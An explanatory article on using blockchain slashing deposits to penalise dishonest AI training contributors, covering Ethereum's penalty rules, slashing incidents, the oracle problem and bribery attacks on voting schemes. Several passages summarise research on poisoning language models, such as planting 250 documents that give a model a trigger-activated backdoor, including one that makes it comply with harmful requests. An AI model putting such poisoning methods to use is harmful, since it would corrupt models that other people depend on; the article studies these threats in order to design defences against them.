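# Slashing as a model for penalising AI training contributors, and the oracle problem

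## What are bonded deposits, and why apply them to AI training?

A bonded deposit is money that someone locks up before taking on a task and forfeits if they break its rules, like a tenant's security deposit. Many blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, use software to enforce such deposits. Participants lock up coins, and if anyone proves that a participant broke a rule, the software automatically takes some or all of that participant's coins, with no court involved. This is called slashing. Several research groups and companies have proposed similar penalties for people who supply data, computing power or model updates to AI training, and a few have built them.

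### Blockchains, smart contracts and stakes

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, with no single owner. They add new entries in batches called blocks. Each block contains a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint, of the block before it, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed, because the later hashes would stop matching. Facts in this record, or that a program can compute from it, are on-chain. Everything else is off-chain, which nearly always includes a training run's model and data, because storage on a blockchain is expensive. Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, cited a cost of about $65,000 for uploading MNIST, a small practice set of handwritten digits, to the Ethereum blockchain.

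A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. The computers in the blockchain's network all run the program and agree on the result. It can hold coins and pay them out when a condition is met.

A blockchain also needs a way to choose the next block. Bitcoin uses a lottery in which computers use electricity to guess hashes, and the winner adds the block. Under proof of stake, participants called validators lock up coins as a deposit and vote on blocks, with larger deposits giving them more influence. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to this system in September 2022. A validator who signs votes for two rival blocks can lose part of the deposit.

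Contributors have to deposit the money first because a smart contract, as Harris and Waggoner point out, has no way to make a user pay, so it can only keep what it already holds. A court, by contrast, can fine someone afterwards and send bailiffs.

### What happens in a training run

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them by repetition. The computer takes a small batch of data, measures how wrong the model's output is, and calculates the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which a change would increase the error, and how steeply. It then moves each weight a small step the other way:

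θ ← θ − εg

where θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and ε for the step size, known as the learning rate. That is one gradient update, and a run consists of a great many of them. When several machines share the work, each computes updates from its own portion of the data and sends them to the others, which combine them.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. A random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and anyone who has it can reproduce the same shuffling of the data and other random choices. With a checkpoint, the data, the seed and the training settings, an outsider can replay part of the training run and check whether the result matches what the trainer reported.

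The trainer could still cheat by swapping in different checkpoints after learning which stretch the outsider will examine. To prevent this, the trainer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the files, on the blockchain. The files stay off-chain, but if the trainer changes them later, they will no longer match the fingerprint.

### Who contributes, and how they cheat

A contributor is anyone who supplies data, computation or model updates to a training run they do not control. The three main kinds are data suppliers, outsourced compute providers, and participants in open training networks.

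Data suppliers have produced the best-documented misconduct. OpenAI relies on contractors to rate and correct its chatbot's answers, with more than ten thousand people on some projects. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several lost their jobs for having a chatbot do the work. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they had rated answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one as sabotage. Contractors for Scale AI, a data-labelling company, submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot text on a project for Google in 2023 and 2024, and in many cases were still paid, according to an investigation by the magazine Inc summarised in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore). Scale AI disputes this and told Inc that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything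 reached customers.

Outsourced compute providers rent out hardware and run training jobs specified by their customers. For example, a hospital or a bank might want to adapt an existing open model to its own records without buying the machines. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) present *OVIG*, a system for checking such jobs, and list ways a provider can shortchange the customer. The provider can skip part of the data, reuse old gradients instead of calculating new ones, or do the arithmetic at lower precision than agreed, which is faster and cheaper. The researchers staged these cheats themselves, so their work doesn't show how often real providers cheat. They do explain why a customer might never find out, since the customer normally receives only the finished model.

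Open training networks let anyone with suitable hardware join a shared training run over the internet and earn cryptocurrency for useful updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that trained a language model with 1.2 billion weights. Everyone can read the updates its participants publish, which makes two kinds of fraud easy. A participant can copy someone else's update and post it before the round closes, or register several times and submit the same work under each name.

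Most of these faults are either false compute claims or poisoning. A contributor makes a false compute claim by saying they trained as declared when they skipped or altered steps, or misreported the amount of computation. Examples include copying another participant's update and secretly lowering the precision. Poisoning means supplying data or updates meant to make the model worse or give it a hidden behaviour. A hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the prompt, is called a backdoor.

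Cheats' motives differ widely. Someone who makes a false compute claim wants full pay for less work, and doesn't mind if the model turns out well. A poisoner wants to control or damage the model, and may need very little access to succeed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included planted documents. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the planted text made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) demonstrates another route, which is to poison decentralised reinforcement learning,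 where participants train on answers that they generate and share with one another.

This difference matters for any deposit scheme. A provider who cheats on compute can never save more than the job would have cost to do properly, an amount the customer can estimate. The gain from a backdoor has no such limit, because it depends on who ends up using the model and for what, and it may be many times what the job pays. Su and colleagues therefore count the two gains separately when they calculate what a dishonest provider stands to earn.

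The families do not correspond exactly to the kinds of contributor. A compute provider can plant a backdoor while running a customer's job. The contractor who pastes in chatbot text fits neither family very well. The motive is to save effort, as in a false compute claim, but the contractor promised no computation, and the harm is to the data, as in poisoning. Intent is also hard to infer from the result. The self-described saboteur who spoke to Cox sometimes chose at random out of indifference and sometimes chose badly on purpose, and the two could have produced the same rating on any single question.

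### Why a deposit looks attractive

The usual remedies for bad work are to withhold pay, dismiss the worker or sue. Suing requires a name, an address and a defendant with money. The network that Lidin and colleagues describe asks participants for no identification, so the victim of a poisoned update might have nobody to sue. Other contributors can be identified but live abroad, or earn so little that winning in court would not cover the lawyer's bill. Both are common in data labelling. According to Landymore, many of Scale AI's workers were underpaid and overseas.

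Dismissing contributors works only if they can't come back. Some of the spammers Scale AI caught reportedly returned by using a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from. In an open network, a dismissed contributor needs only a new account to rejoin.

A deposit avoids much of this. The contract already holds the money, so nobody has to find or identify the cheat to collect the penalty. A cheat who returns under a new name must pay a new deposit. The deposit also gives a contributor who does not care about future work something to lose beyond their pay.

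Deposits also burden honest contributors, who have to tie up money in advance and risk losing it by mistake. Data labellers on low wages are among the worst placed to do either. One of Harris and Waggoner's designs uses points and badges instead of money to keep the barrier to entry low. The objection is weaker for owners of serious hardware. For *Covenant-72B*, a later and much larger open run, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, and anyone who can afford those can probably afford a deposit.

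The harder problem is that a blockchain contains only its own records, so whether a contributor trained as promised or poisoned the data has to be reported by someone, who could be mistaken or lying. This is the oracle problem, and how far slashing can be applied to AI training depends largely on whether there is a way around it.

### From proof of useful work to open training networks

Deposits for AI contributors go back at least to 2019, when Harris and Waggoner, then at Microsoft Research, published a scheme in which a contributor submits a labelled example together with a deposit. After a waiting period, for which they suggest a week or more, the contributor can reclaim the deposit if the current model's prediction matches the label. If it doesn't match, other contributors whose own data has already passed this check can claim a share of the deposit. The scheme therefore uses the model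 to check its own training data, which works only if the model is mostly right to begin with, as the two researchers acknowledge. A follow-up, *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (2020), kept these steps and tested different models on three datasets.

In January 2020, Lihu, Du and colleagues went further in *A Proof of Useful Work for Artificial Intelligence on the Blockchain* and made training part of the blockchain itself. They objected that Bitcoin's lottery wastes electricity on guesses that have no other use. Others had suggested having miners train neural networks, but Lihu and colleagues argued that in one such design, Coin.AI, miners could get away with doing little or no work. In their own design, a client posts a training task and a fee, and the network assigns the task at random among participants who have locked up deposits. Some participants,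 called miners, do the training, while others, called supervisors, log every message. After each training step, a miner receives a limited number of lottery tickets, which the software derives from the weights and gradients the miner has just computed. If a ticket wins, the network picks ten verifiers to repeat that step and check that the numbers agree. A miner who invented the numbers fails this check and earns no new coins.

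A miner who skips assigned steps loses 5% of the deposit, and a supervisor who does so loses 10%. A miner who submits an invalid block forfeits the deposit. The system distributes what it takes from dishonest participants among the honest ones.

Poisoning is handled differently, and this part of the design is less developed. Supervisors are supposed to watch for miners who send huge or fake gradients and put them on a public blacklist, after which a separate group, the evaluators, confiscates their deposits. Lihu and colleagues point to published filters that could help with detection, but they rely on the supervisors' judgement and assume that most participants are honest. There was therefore a distinction from the start between false computation, which re-running a step can expose, and poisoning, which someone has to judge.

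None of this ran at scale. In the published demonstration, three miners trained a small network on handwritten digits, all on one rented machine. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, covers several related designs and raises a question that remains open for all of them: how a protocol can check whether a model update is valid without repeating the training.

The open networks grew anyway. According to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), participants in one section of Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for AI work, had trained models of up to 14 billion weights by August 2024, although each participant had to fit a whole model on their own machine. The shared run of 1.2 billion weights followed in 2025. By March 2026 Lidin and colleagues had used the same blockchain to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments)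 of text. Strangers did the training together over ordinary internet connections. The model performs roughly on a par with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, but is far behind the best models of 2026.

The 2025 run required no deposit for the training itself. Participants who cheated lost score and reward, and only the validators who did the scoring had a stake at risk. Newer proposals spread the risk more widely. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) concerns federated learning, in which participants train on their own data and share only the updates. It proposes taking 30% of a participant's stake for an invalid proof that the updates add up correctly, and 10% for a failure that keeps a round from finishing. *DICE* (2026), from October, locks its validators' stakes and rewards until they have completed a set number of further tasks without a detected fault, and may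 destroy the stakes of validators caught at fault.

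## How does slashing work in proof of stake?

### Nothing at stake

A blockchain sometimes splits into two rival histories when two participants add different blocks on top of the same parent, either by accident or because one of them is attacking. Someone could then double spend by paying for a car in one history and keeping the coins in the other, so participants need a reason to settle on one branch.

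When the chain splits, Bitcoin's miners have a reason to support only one branch, because guessing hashes uses electricity and each guess counts towards only one branch. Signing a vote takes almost no resources, so in a proof-of-stake system with rewards and no penalties, a validator would do best by voting for both branches and collecting the reward on whichever won. If every validator did this, the split might never end, which is known as the "nothing at stake" problem.

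Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's lead founder, described a remedy in early 2014 and named it Slasher because it was so harsh, according to Benjamin Edgington's chapter *Slashing* in the Eth2 Book. Ethereum later built on the design in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017). Under Casper, a validator can lose its entire deposit if anyone proves that it signed two contradictory messages, which is called equivocation.

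### Two rules and a proof

Casper's validators vote only on checkpoints, which are every hundredth block. A checkpoint's height is its block number divided by 100, so block 500 is the checkpoint at height 5. To vote, a validator signs a message naming two checkpoints on the same branch, an earlier source and a later target. Roughly, the vote means "I accept the source and want to move on from there to the target".

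When validators with at least two thirds of all deposits vote for the same source and target, their votes form a link. A checkpoint becomes justified when a link reaches it from a justified checkpoint, and the first block counts as justified from the start. A justified checkpoint becomes final once there is also a link from it to the checkpoint directly after it, and honest participants never reverse a final checkpoint.

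A validator loses its deposit for breaking either of two rules. Here s and t stand for a vote's source and target, and h for height:

- No double votes: a validator must not sign two different votes with targets at the same height, h(t₁) = h(t₂).
- No surround votes: a validator must not sign one vote inside the span of another, h(s₁) < h(s₂) < h(t₂) < h(t₁).

Under these rules, two conflicting checkpoints can both become final only if validators holding at least a third of all deposits break a rule. Buterin and Griffith call this accountable safety. The proof is short and can be followed using an example of nine validators with equal deposits, where a link needs six votes.

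Suppose checkpoints A and B lie on rival branches, both at height 5, and both become final. At least six of the nine validators must have voted for A, and at least six for B. That makes at least twelve votes from nine validators, so at least three voted for both, which breaks the rule against double votes. As a fraction, at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of the validators broke the rule.

Now suppose that A is at height 5 and B is at height 8. Since A is final, a link connects height 5 to height 6 on A's branch. A series of links must also connect the first block to B on the other branch. If any of these lands on height 5 or 6, at least three validators cast double votes, as before. If none does, one link must jump over both heights, for example from 4 to 7. Six validators signed that jump, and six signed the step from 5 to 6 that lies inside it. At least three signed both, so they committed a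 surround vote.

Honest validators also need protection from slashing. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines accountable safety to require that, when safety fails, a cryptographic proof identifies at least a certain number of violators and, except with negligible probability, no honest validators. Buterin and Griffith also prove that if two thirds of validators follow the protocol, they can always finalise a new checkpoint without anyone breaking a rule. Without this guarantee, an honest validator might have to break a rule and lose its deposit to keep the chain running.

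### What happens to a slashed validator

Ethereum enforces both Casper rules and also slashes a validator who proposes two different blocks for the same slot, the twelve-second turn in which one validator may add a block. If a validator casts a double vote, another participant's software can detect it by comparing the signed votes sent across the network. The next validator to propose a block can include the two votes as evidence. The other computers check the signatures and apply the penalties automatically.

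The proposer earns a reward of 1/4096 of the culprit's balance. For a validator with 32 ETH, the standard deposit in Ethereum's own coin, that is about 0.0078 ETH. Ethereum's code allows a separate payment to whoever found the evidence, but Edgington explains that the network doesn't use it because a proposer could copy someone else's report. According to Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum*, a reason to keep the reward small is that a large one would encourage spam and false reports. So far, enough people have searched for violations for free. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found that about 81% of violations up to May 2023 were detected within ten slots, or two minutes.

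The offending validator immediately loses an initial penalty, also 1/4096 of its balance, and the software puts it in the queue to leave. The rest of its deposit stays locked for about 36 days. Throughout that time, the software treats the validator as absent and charges it for every vote it misses. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts these charges at about 0.05 ETH in total, which is roughly six times the initial penalty.

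Halfway through the lock, the software deducts a correlation penalty, which depends on how many others Ethereum slashed at around the same time:

correlation penalty = min(B, 3SB/T)

B is the validator's balance, T is the total balance of all active validators, and S is the total balance of validators slashed in the 18 days before and after this one was. The penalty grows with S because one validator that contradicts itself poses little danger, while many doing so together may be trying to finalise conflicting histories. Such an attack needs a third of all deposits, so the formula multiplies by three to make the penalty equal the validator's whole balance when S reaches a third of T.

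If Ethereum slashes 1% of all deposits within the window, a validator with 32 ETH owes 3 × 0.01 × 32 = 0.96 ETH. If it slashes one third, the validator owes its entire deposit, 3 × 1/3 × 32 = 32 ETH.

The 1% case also shows why rounding matters. Until 2025 the software rounded the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ETH, so 0.96 became zero. Ethereum changed this in the Pectra upgrade of that year. Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification for the part of Pectra that governs validators, calculates the penalty for each ETH of balance in gwei, or billionths of an ETH. The rounding now makes almost no difference. For a validator with 32 ETH, the two versions give:

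| Deposits slashed in the window | Before Pectra | Since Pectra |
|---|---|---|
| One validator with 32 ETH, out of 24 million ETH | 0 | 0.00013 ETH |
| 1% | 0 | 0.96 ETH |
| 2% | 1 ETH | 1.92 ETH |
| One third | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

The initial penalty changed much more. When Ethereum's proof-of-stake chain started in 2020, it was 1/128 of the balance, or 0.25 ETH for a standard validator. Two upgrades raised it to 1/64 and then 1/32, which is 1 ETH. Pectra cut it to 1/4096 because it also raised the maximum balance on which a validator can earn rewards, from 32 to 2,048 ETH. Ethereum's developers wanted large operators to merge their small validators into bigger ones. mike and barnabé (2023) pointed out in *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* that a merged validator with the maximum balance would have lost 64 ETH at once under the old fraction, even for an isolated mistake. Under the new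 one it loses 0.5 ETH. In the discussion below the post, one of them called the correlation penalty the main economic guarantee and favoured removing the initial penalty.

The initial penalty and the proposer's reward are now equal, so an operator who uses one of its validators to report another gets the initial penalty back. The reported validator is still penalised over the 36 days and removed, so the operator has little to gain. But Edgington explained the initial penalty as a way to make deliberate self-slashing somewhat costly, and it no longer does that.

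These values still apply. By late November 2026, Ethereum's developers had scheduled the next upgrade, Glamsterdam, for December 15 on the Hoodi test network but had set no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

### Nearly all the culprits were careless

Slashing is rare. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* counted 414 slashed validators by February 2024, out of about 1,174,000 that had ever made a deposit. By June 2026 the total had reached 573, in 151 incidents, according to Rated's running record, *Slashings*.

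Nearly all of these slashings seem to have been accidents. As far as Edgington could determine, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same validator keys on two machines at once, perhaps to have a backup if one failed. The two machines can receive blocks in a slightly different order and so form different views of the chain. Each then signs an honest vote based on its own view, but the two votes contradict each other and are signed with the same key. In the one exception, a proposer attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to validators.

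Experienced operators also get slashed. In Rated's record, the operators with the most slashed validators are Kraken, a large cryptocurrency exchange, with 108, and Bitcoin Suisse, a financial company, with 99.

In the best-documented case, on September 10, 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) lists one slashed at 11:51 UTC and another 39, belonging to the staking company Ankr, about an hour and a half later. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* also gives the total as 40, but a CoinDesk story reposted by Cryptonewz (2025) gives 39.

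All 40 used SSV, a service that spreads the running of each validator across several operators, partly to prevent this kind of mistake. Ankr confirmed that during maintenance it had accidentally started a second copy of its 39 validators outside SSV. For the remaining validator, SSV found only one signature in its logs, so the other must have come from elsewhere, but SSV was still investigating the source. SSV has an interest in blaming its customers, but EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), a note from a community of Ethereum validators, also attributed the slashings to operator error and not to SSV's software.

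Nobody's funds were wiped out, so CryptoSlate's headline is badly wrong about the penalty. The article suggests that the group might have lost more than $52,000 if the others fared like one validator that reportedly lost 0.3 ETH. But that validator had about 2,020 ETH, according to Cryptonewz, and penalties grow with the balance. (Even the 0.3 is doubtful, since the immediate penalty of 1/4096 would be 0.49 ETH on that balance.) An ordinary validator with 32 ETH loses 0.0078 ETH at once and about 0.05 ETH while it waits. If Ethereum slashed 40 such validators together, the correlation penalty would add only about 0.005 ETH for each, based on the 2023 total of 24 million ETH given by mike and barnabé. The three penalties together come to about 0.2% of the deposit.

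Ethereum thus punishes accidents only lightly when few validators are involved, because it uses the number of validators as a rough substitute for intent. This works well for a company of Ankr's size, but an honest operator with a third of all deposits would lose everything if it made a serious configuration mistake, just as an attacker would. The formula at least gives large operators a good reason not to run all their validators on one system.

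Edgington thinks the old initial penalty was unduly harsh because in practice it mostly hit small operators who had set up their machines badly. But he also notes that Buterin wanted the penalty for double proposals specifically to discourage people from running a main and a backup machine at the same time. On that view, the rule is partly meant to prevent accidents, because careless duplication produces the same contradictory messages as an attack.

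The record provides much less evidence about deterrence. No large coalition has tried to finalise two conflicting histories on Ethereum, and we can't tell from the slashings alone whether deposits deterred attackers or nobody was planning to attack.

### Catching the culprit before the money is gone

Accountable safety guarantees that evidence exists, but not that the penalty can be collected. The culprits might withdraw their deposits before anyone sees the evidence. If the network has split into two histories, participants may also disagree about which one should record the penalty.

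Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, set out three requirements for slashing to work against an attack of this kind:

- The attack must leave behind a "certificate of guilt" that identifies at least some of the culprits.
- All honest participants must receive the certificate before the culprits can cash out.
- Honest participants must then be able to agree on a new state of the ledger, with the deposits removed, even though the attacker was powerful enough to break their agreement in the first place.

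Slashing was meant to penalise the attacker and nobody else. Bitcoin has no such penalty. A successful attack might crash its price, or its users might respond by changing the hash function, which would make the attacker's specialised mining machines useless. Either would hurt honest miners just as much.

Without a penalty, an attack can be cheap. Budish showed in earlier work that the attacker pays only for tying up capital while the attack lasts. If validators roughly break even, the network's rewards per time step, d, equal the cost of keeping everyone's deposits locked for that step. An attacker who needs A times the total deposits for T steps therefore pays about A × d × T. Matching all existing deposits for an hour would cost about as much as the network pays its validators in an hour, a tiny fraction of what the deposits are worth. With slashing, the attacker also risks losing the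 capital they deposited.

Budish and colleagues prove that slashing can work only if honest validators stay online and there is a known limit on how long messages take to arrive.

No protocol can guarantee targeted punishment of an attacker who controls half or more of the resources in a network where messages arrive on time but honest participants may go offline whenever they like. Suppose there are two equal groups, X and Y, and the members of X are attackers. They cut themselves off and build a private history, behaving exactly as honest participants would if everyone in Y had gone offline. The protocol has to allow this because it must keep running when people leave. Later, X publishes its history. A newcomer now sees two groups of equal size, each apparently never having heard from the other, and has no proof of which one is lying. Any rule that took X's money would take money from honest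 participants if the roles were reversed. This result covers Bitcoin and proof-of-stake systems that just follow the longest chain.

If honest validators always stay online but messages can be late by an unknown amount, slashing already fails against an attacker with one third of the resources. Suppose there are three equal groups, X, Y and Z, and Y is the attacker. A network fault separates X from Z. Y votes with X as if Z had gone silent, and with Z as if X had gone silent. Each side therefore has two thirds of the votes and confirms its own history. X and Z each hold only half of the evidence that Y equivocated, so Y can withdraw its stake and sell it before they combine the two halves. No fixed withdrawal delay solves this, because the fault could last longer than the delay.

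If both assumptions hold, slashing can punish any attacker who holds less than two thirds of all deposits, without harming honest validators. Budish and colleagues construct a proof-of-stake protocol that does this with two time limits. One is for normal operation and may be seconds or less. The other is the longest that honest participants would need to reach one another in an emergency, by telephone if necessary, and may be days or weeks. The protocol uses the shorter limit until there is an attack, and the longer one to recover.

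Existing protocols of this type vote in two rounds, which is too few for the evidence to reach everyone in time. The new protocol adds a third round. An attacker with less than two thirds of deposits can't complete a vote alone, so at least one honest validator always takes part and can pass on what it saw. After an attack, the honest validators use a separate procedure to agree on a new starting block that leaves out the culprits' deposits. Two thirds is the best possible limit for a protocol that has to keep running when attackers hold up to a third of deposits. A protocol that can stall more easily could punish larger attackers.

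Ethereum's design is similar but lacks the third round, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The results still explain some features that would otherwise look arbitrary. Validators must wait before withdrawing because evidence needs time to spread. Buterin and Griffith originally suggested a wait of about four months. Ethereum also gradually reduces the deposits of absent validators when too many are missing for the chain to finalise anything, which helps enforce the assumption that honest validators stay online.

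Even with a withdrawal delay, validators who left long ago have no deposits left to slash, so a group that once held two thirds of deposits could use its old keys to sign a false version of the chain's history. Buterin and Griffith propose that participants connect at least once every month or two and refuse to reverse anything they have already seen become final.

### Other networks, other penalties

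Not all proof-of-stake networks use Ethereum's rules. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) surveys the proof-of-stake networks among the 100 largest cryptocurrencies, plus a few smaller ones with unusual rules. It sorts the triggers for penalties into harmful behaviour, such as signing two blocks or leaving out transactions, and non-participation, which mostly means being offline.

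Networks respond to these triggers differently. Cosmos penalises double signing and downtime, and can suspend a validator ("jailing") or exclude it permanently ("tombstoning"). Polkadot uses proportional penalties for equivocation. On Tezos, one participant can denounce another for double signing, and the offender forfeits its deposit. Many networks suspend validators instead of expelling them, possibly because an expelled validator could return under a new name. A few allow appeals, or let a committee outside the blockchain change a penalty.

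Some large networks have no automatic penalties. Solana has run since 2020, and Helius' *Bringing Slashing to Solana* reports that no validator there had ever been slashed, although people had called for it for years. A network can evidently operate for a long time without slashing, regardless of the theorems about its protection against a determined attacker.

Alston and colleagues can't say why the rules vary so much. Some networks may have fitted penalties to their needs, and others may have copied a competitor or kept a default setting, but the documentation is often too poor to tell. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any network's percentages as a tested standard. Alston and colleagues' reasoning about withdrawal delays is easier to apply elsewhere. If the delay is very short, cheats can leave before anyone catches them. If it is very long, people come to regard the deposit as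 an entry fee they have already spent, so the threat of losing it does little to deter them.

### Why equivocation is easy to punish

The evidence against an equivocating validator consists of messages that it signed. Nobody else can produce them without its secret key, so nobody has to trust the accuser, who may be a rival hoping to see the validator punished. The signature also identifies the validator's deposit, since the blockchain records which key each deposit belongs to.

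The proof is also short, requiring only two signed messages, a check of their signatures and a comparison of a few numbers. Earlier versions of Casper had four slashing conditions, some of which depended on previous events on the chain. Buterin and Griffith removed those to keep the proof short, so that anyone could judge two votes without knowing the chain's history. Equivocation is therefore an objectively attributable fault, meaning that a program can prove it from signed or committed data alone.

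Slashing ignores intent because two contradictory votes threaten the ledger equally whether they come from an attack or a mistake. Alston and colleagues argue that under a rule based on motive, real attackers would disguise their attacks as mistakes and some honest operators would fail to prove their innocence. Courts deal with this through evidence and discretion, which blockchains mostly lack. Honest operators can avoid the penalty by never running the same key in two places, and ignoring intent would be hard to defend if they couldn't.

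Even within a blockchain, other faults are harder to prove. If a validator's vote never arrives, it may have switched off its machine to save money, its connection may have failed, or others may have blocked its messages. A missing message leaves no signed evidence. Budish and colleagues give this as one reason they focus on conflicting histories, which only a protocol violation can produce, rather than delays, which the network may cause. Ethereum charges absent validators small penalties that add up over time, and slashes only those who sign conflicting messages.

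## What is the oracle problem, and who can rule on faults a blockchain cannot see?

The oracle problem arises because a smart contract can't look anything up on the internet. Every computer in the network has to get the same result from the contract, but two computers that asked the same website at different moments might get different replies, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

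Eigen Labs makes software that lets people put one deposit behind several services. The whitepaper for its EIGEN token gives the example of someone whose job is to report prices to a contract, and who reports that one bitcoin is worth one dollar. Anyone who follows the market can see that this is absurd. But "one dollar" is a valid entry and nothing in the blockchain's data contradicts it, so no program that relies only on that data can prove the reporter wrong.

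Asking more reporters does not fully solve the oracle problem. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) compares two situations. In the first, the truth is B, and 80% of reporters honestly say B while the rest lie and say A. In the second, the truth is A, but an attacker has bribed or controls 80% of reporters, who say B. The record is the same in both situations, with 80% for B and 20% for A, so a program that slashes the minority would punish liars in the first and honest reporters in the second.

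### Three classes of fault

Eigen Labs classifies faults by who can confirm them. A program can confirm an objectively attributable fault, such as equivocation. The blockchain can't check an intersubjectively attributable fault, such as a false report that bitcoin is worth one dollar, but reasonable outside observers would agree that it is a fault.

Nobody can prove to third parties who committed a non-attributable fault. The whitepaper's example is a customer who splits a secret among several storage providers so that none can read it alone. If the secret gets out early, the customer knows that the providers colluded, but everyone else can't rule out that the customer leaked it to frame them.

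In a blog post about the token, Eigen Labs adds a fourth class, subjective "faults", where observers have no reason to agree. Its example is which restaurant in New York is best. Complaints about the quality of training data can easily fall into this class.

Intersubjective faults also differ in how long they stay visible. People can still look up the price of bitcoin on a given day years later, but some faults are visible only to those watching when they happen. If a participant promises to publish a file and holds it back for an hour, someone who checks after the file is out can't tell whether it was there all along.

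Eigen Labs itself places one relevant fault, listing the running of a specific piece of AI code as intersubjective and visible later. Its reason is practical. The fault is objective in principle, but it is hard to write a slashing rule for it. The other placements here follow from the definitions:

| Training fault | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory commitments | Objective | The contributor signed two different fingerprints for the same work, and a contract can compare them. |
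| Missed deadline | Objective if the work was due on-chain, otherwise intersubjective and visible only at the time | A contract can check whether an entry arrived by a certain block, but not whether a file reached other participants. |
| Wrong training step on committed data | Intersubjective, or objective where a contract can check the calculation | Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can replay the step. |
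| False data provenance | Mostly non-attributable | A fingerprint fixes what the data is but not where it came from. |
| Poisoned data | Intersubjective if crude, otherwise subjective or non-attributable | Observers would agree about gibberish, but not about plausible text that someone could have chosen innocently. |
| Backdoor | Intersubjective once the trigger is known, but often non-attributable as to who planted it | Anyone can try a known trigger, but the model's weights carry no signature. |

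The wording of a rule can move a fault from one class to another. Anyone can check compliance with "submit no document longer than 2,000 words", whereas people can argue at length about whether someone broke the rule "do not harm the model". Eigen Labs similarly separates a setup phase, in which participants agree on rules, from an execution phase, in which each participant should be able to apply the rules alone. It advises services to specify exactly which version of the code an operator must run. For training, the specification would have to include the settings, the random seed and how much rounding error to tolerate.

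### Paying people to agree with each other

*SchellingCoin* (Buterin, 2014) proposed one of the earliest ways to get outside facts onto a blockchain without a trusted reporter. Participants first submit a hash of their answer, so that others can't copy it, and reveal the answer in the next block. The software then sorts the answers and rewards everyone whose answer falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

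The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. Buterin asked the reader to imagine two prisoners in separate cells who go free if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Most people would pick 100,000, because it stands out among numbers like 76,241 and 132,156. For a question such as the temperature in Berlin, he expected the truth to stand out in the same way. He also suggested using the scheme for computations. One computer would do the work, voters would check a random 1% of it, and anyone caught giving a wrong answer would lose a deposit.

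With this design, nobody has to decide in advance whom to trust, but it pays people for agreeing, whether or not they are right. A group with more than half the votes can set any answer it likes. Buterin thought a group with 49% could probably do the same by announcing its false answer beforehand and frightening others into joining.

Later versions also take money from voters in the minority. Truthcoin, designed by Paul Sztorc, keeps votes secret as well. According to Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points*, this gives voters a reason to promise an attacker their support and then vote honestly, so the attacker never knows how many votes it has secured. Eigen Labs objects to minority penalties in general because a dishonest majority can use them to slash honest people. In AI training, even an honest majority could cause this. If one expert noticed a subtle backdoor that every other voter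 missed, the expert would be slashed for voting with the minority.

### The bribe that costs nothing if it succeeds

*The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) describes a bribery attack that Buterin credits to Andrew Miller. Suppose a contributor has poisoned a model, and a vote will decide whether to slash them. Each voter earns P = 10 coins for agreeing with the majority and nothing otherwise. The contributor makes a binding promise, for instance by locking money in a smart contract, to pay 11 coins (P plus an epsilon of 1) to everyone who votes not guilty, but only if the majority votes guilty.

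| What most others do | You vote guilty (true) | You vote not guilty (false) |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe, others vote guilty | 10 | 0 |
| No bribe, others vote not guilty | 0 | 10 |
| Bribe, others vote guilty | 10 | 11 |
| Bribe, others vote not guilty | 0 | 10 |

Without the bribe, voters do best by matching everyone else, so they vote honestly if they expect others to. With the bribe, a false vote always pays more: 11 instead of 10 if the others vote honestly, and 10 instead of 0 if they vote falsely. If voters care only about money, they all vote not guilty. The majority then acquits the contributor, who owes nothing.

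The contributor needs enough money to make the promise believable. With 100 voters, the worst outcome is a narrow defeat with 49 votes for acquittal, which would cost the contributor 49 × 11 = 539 coins.

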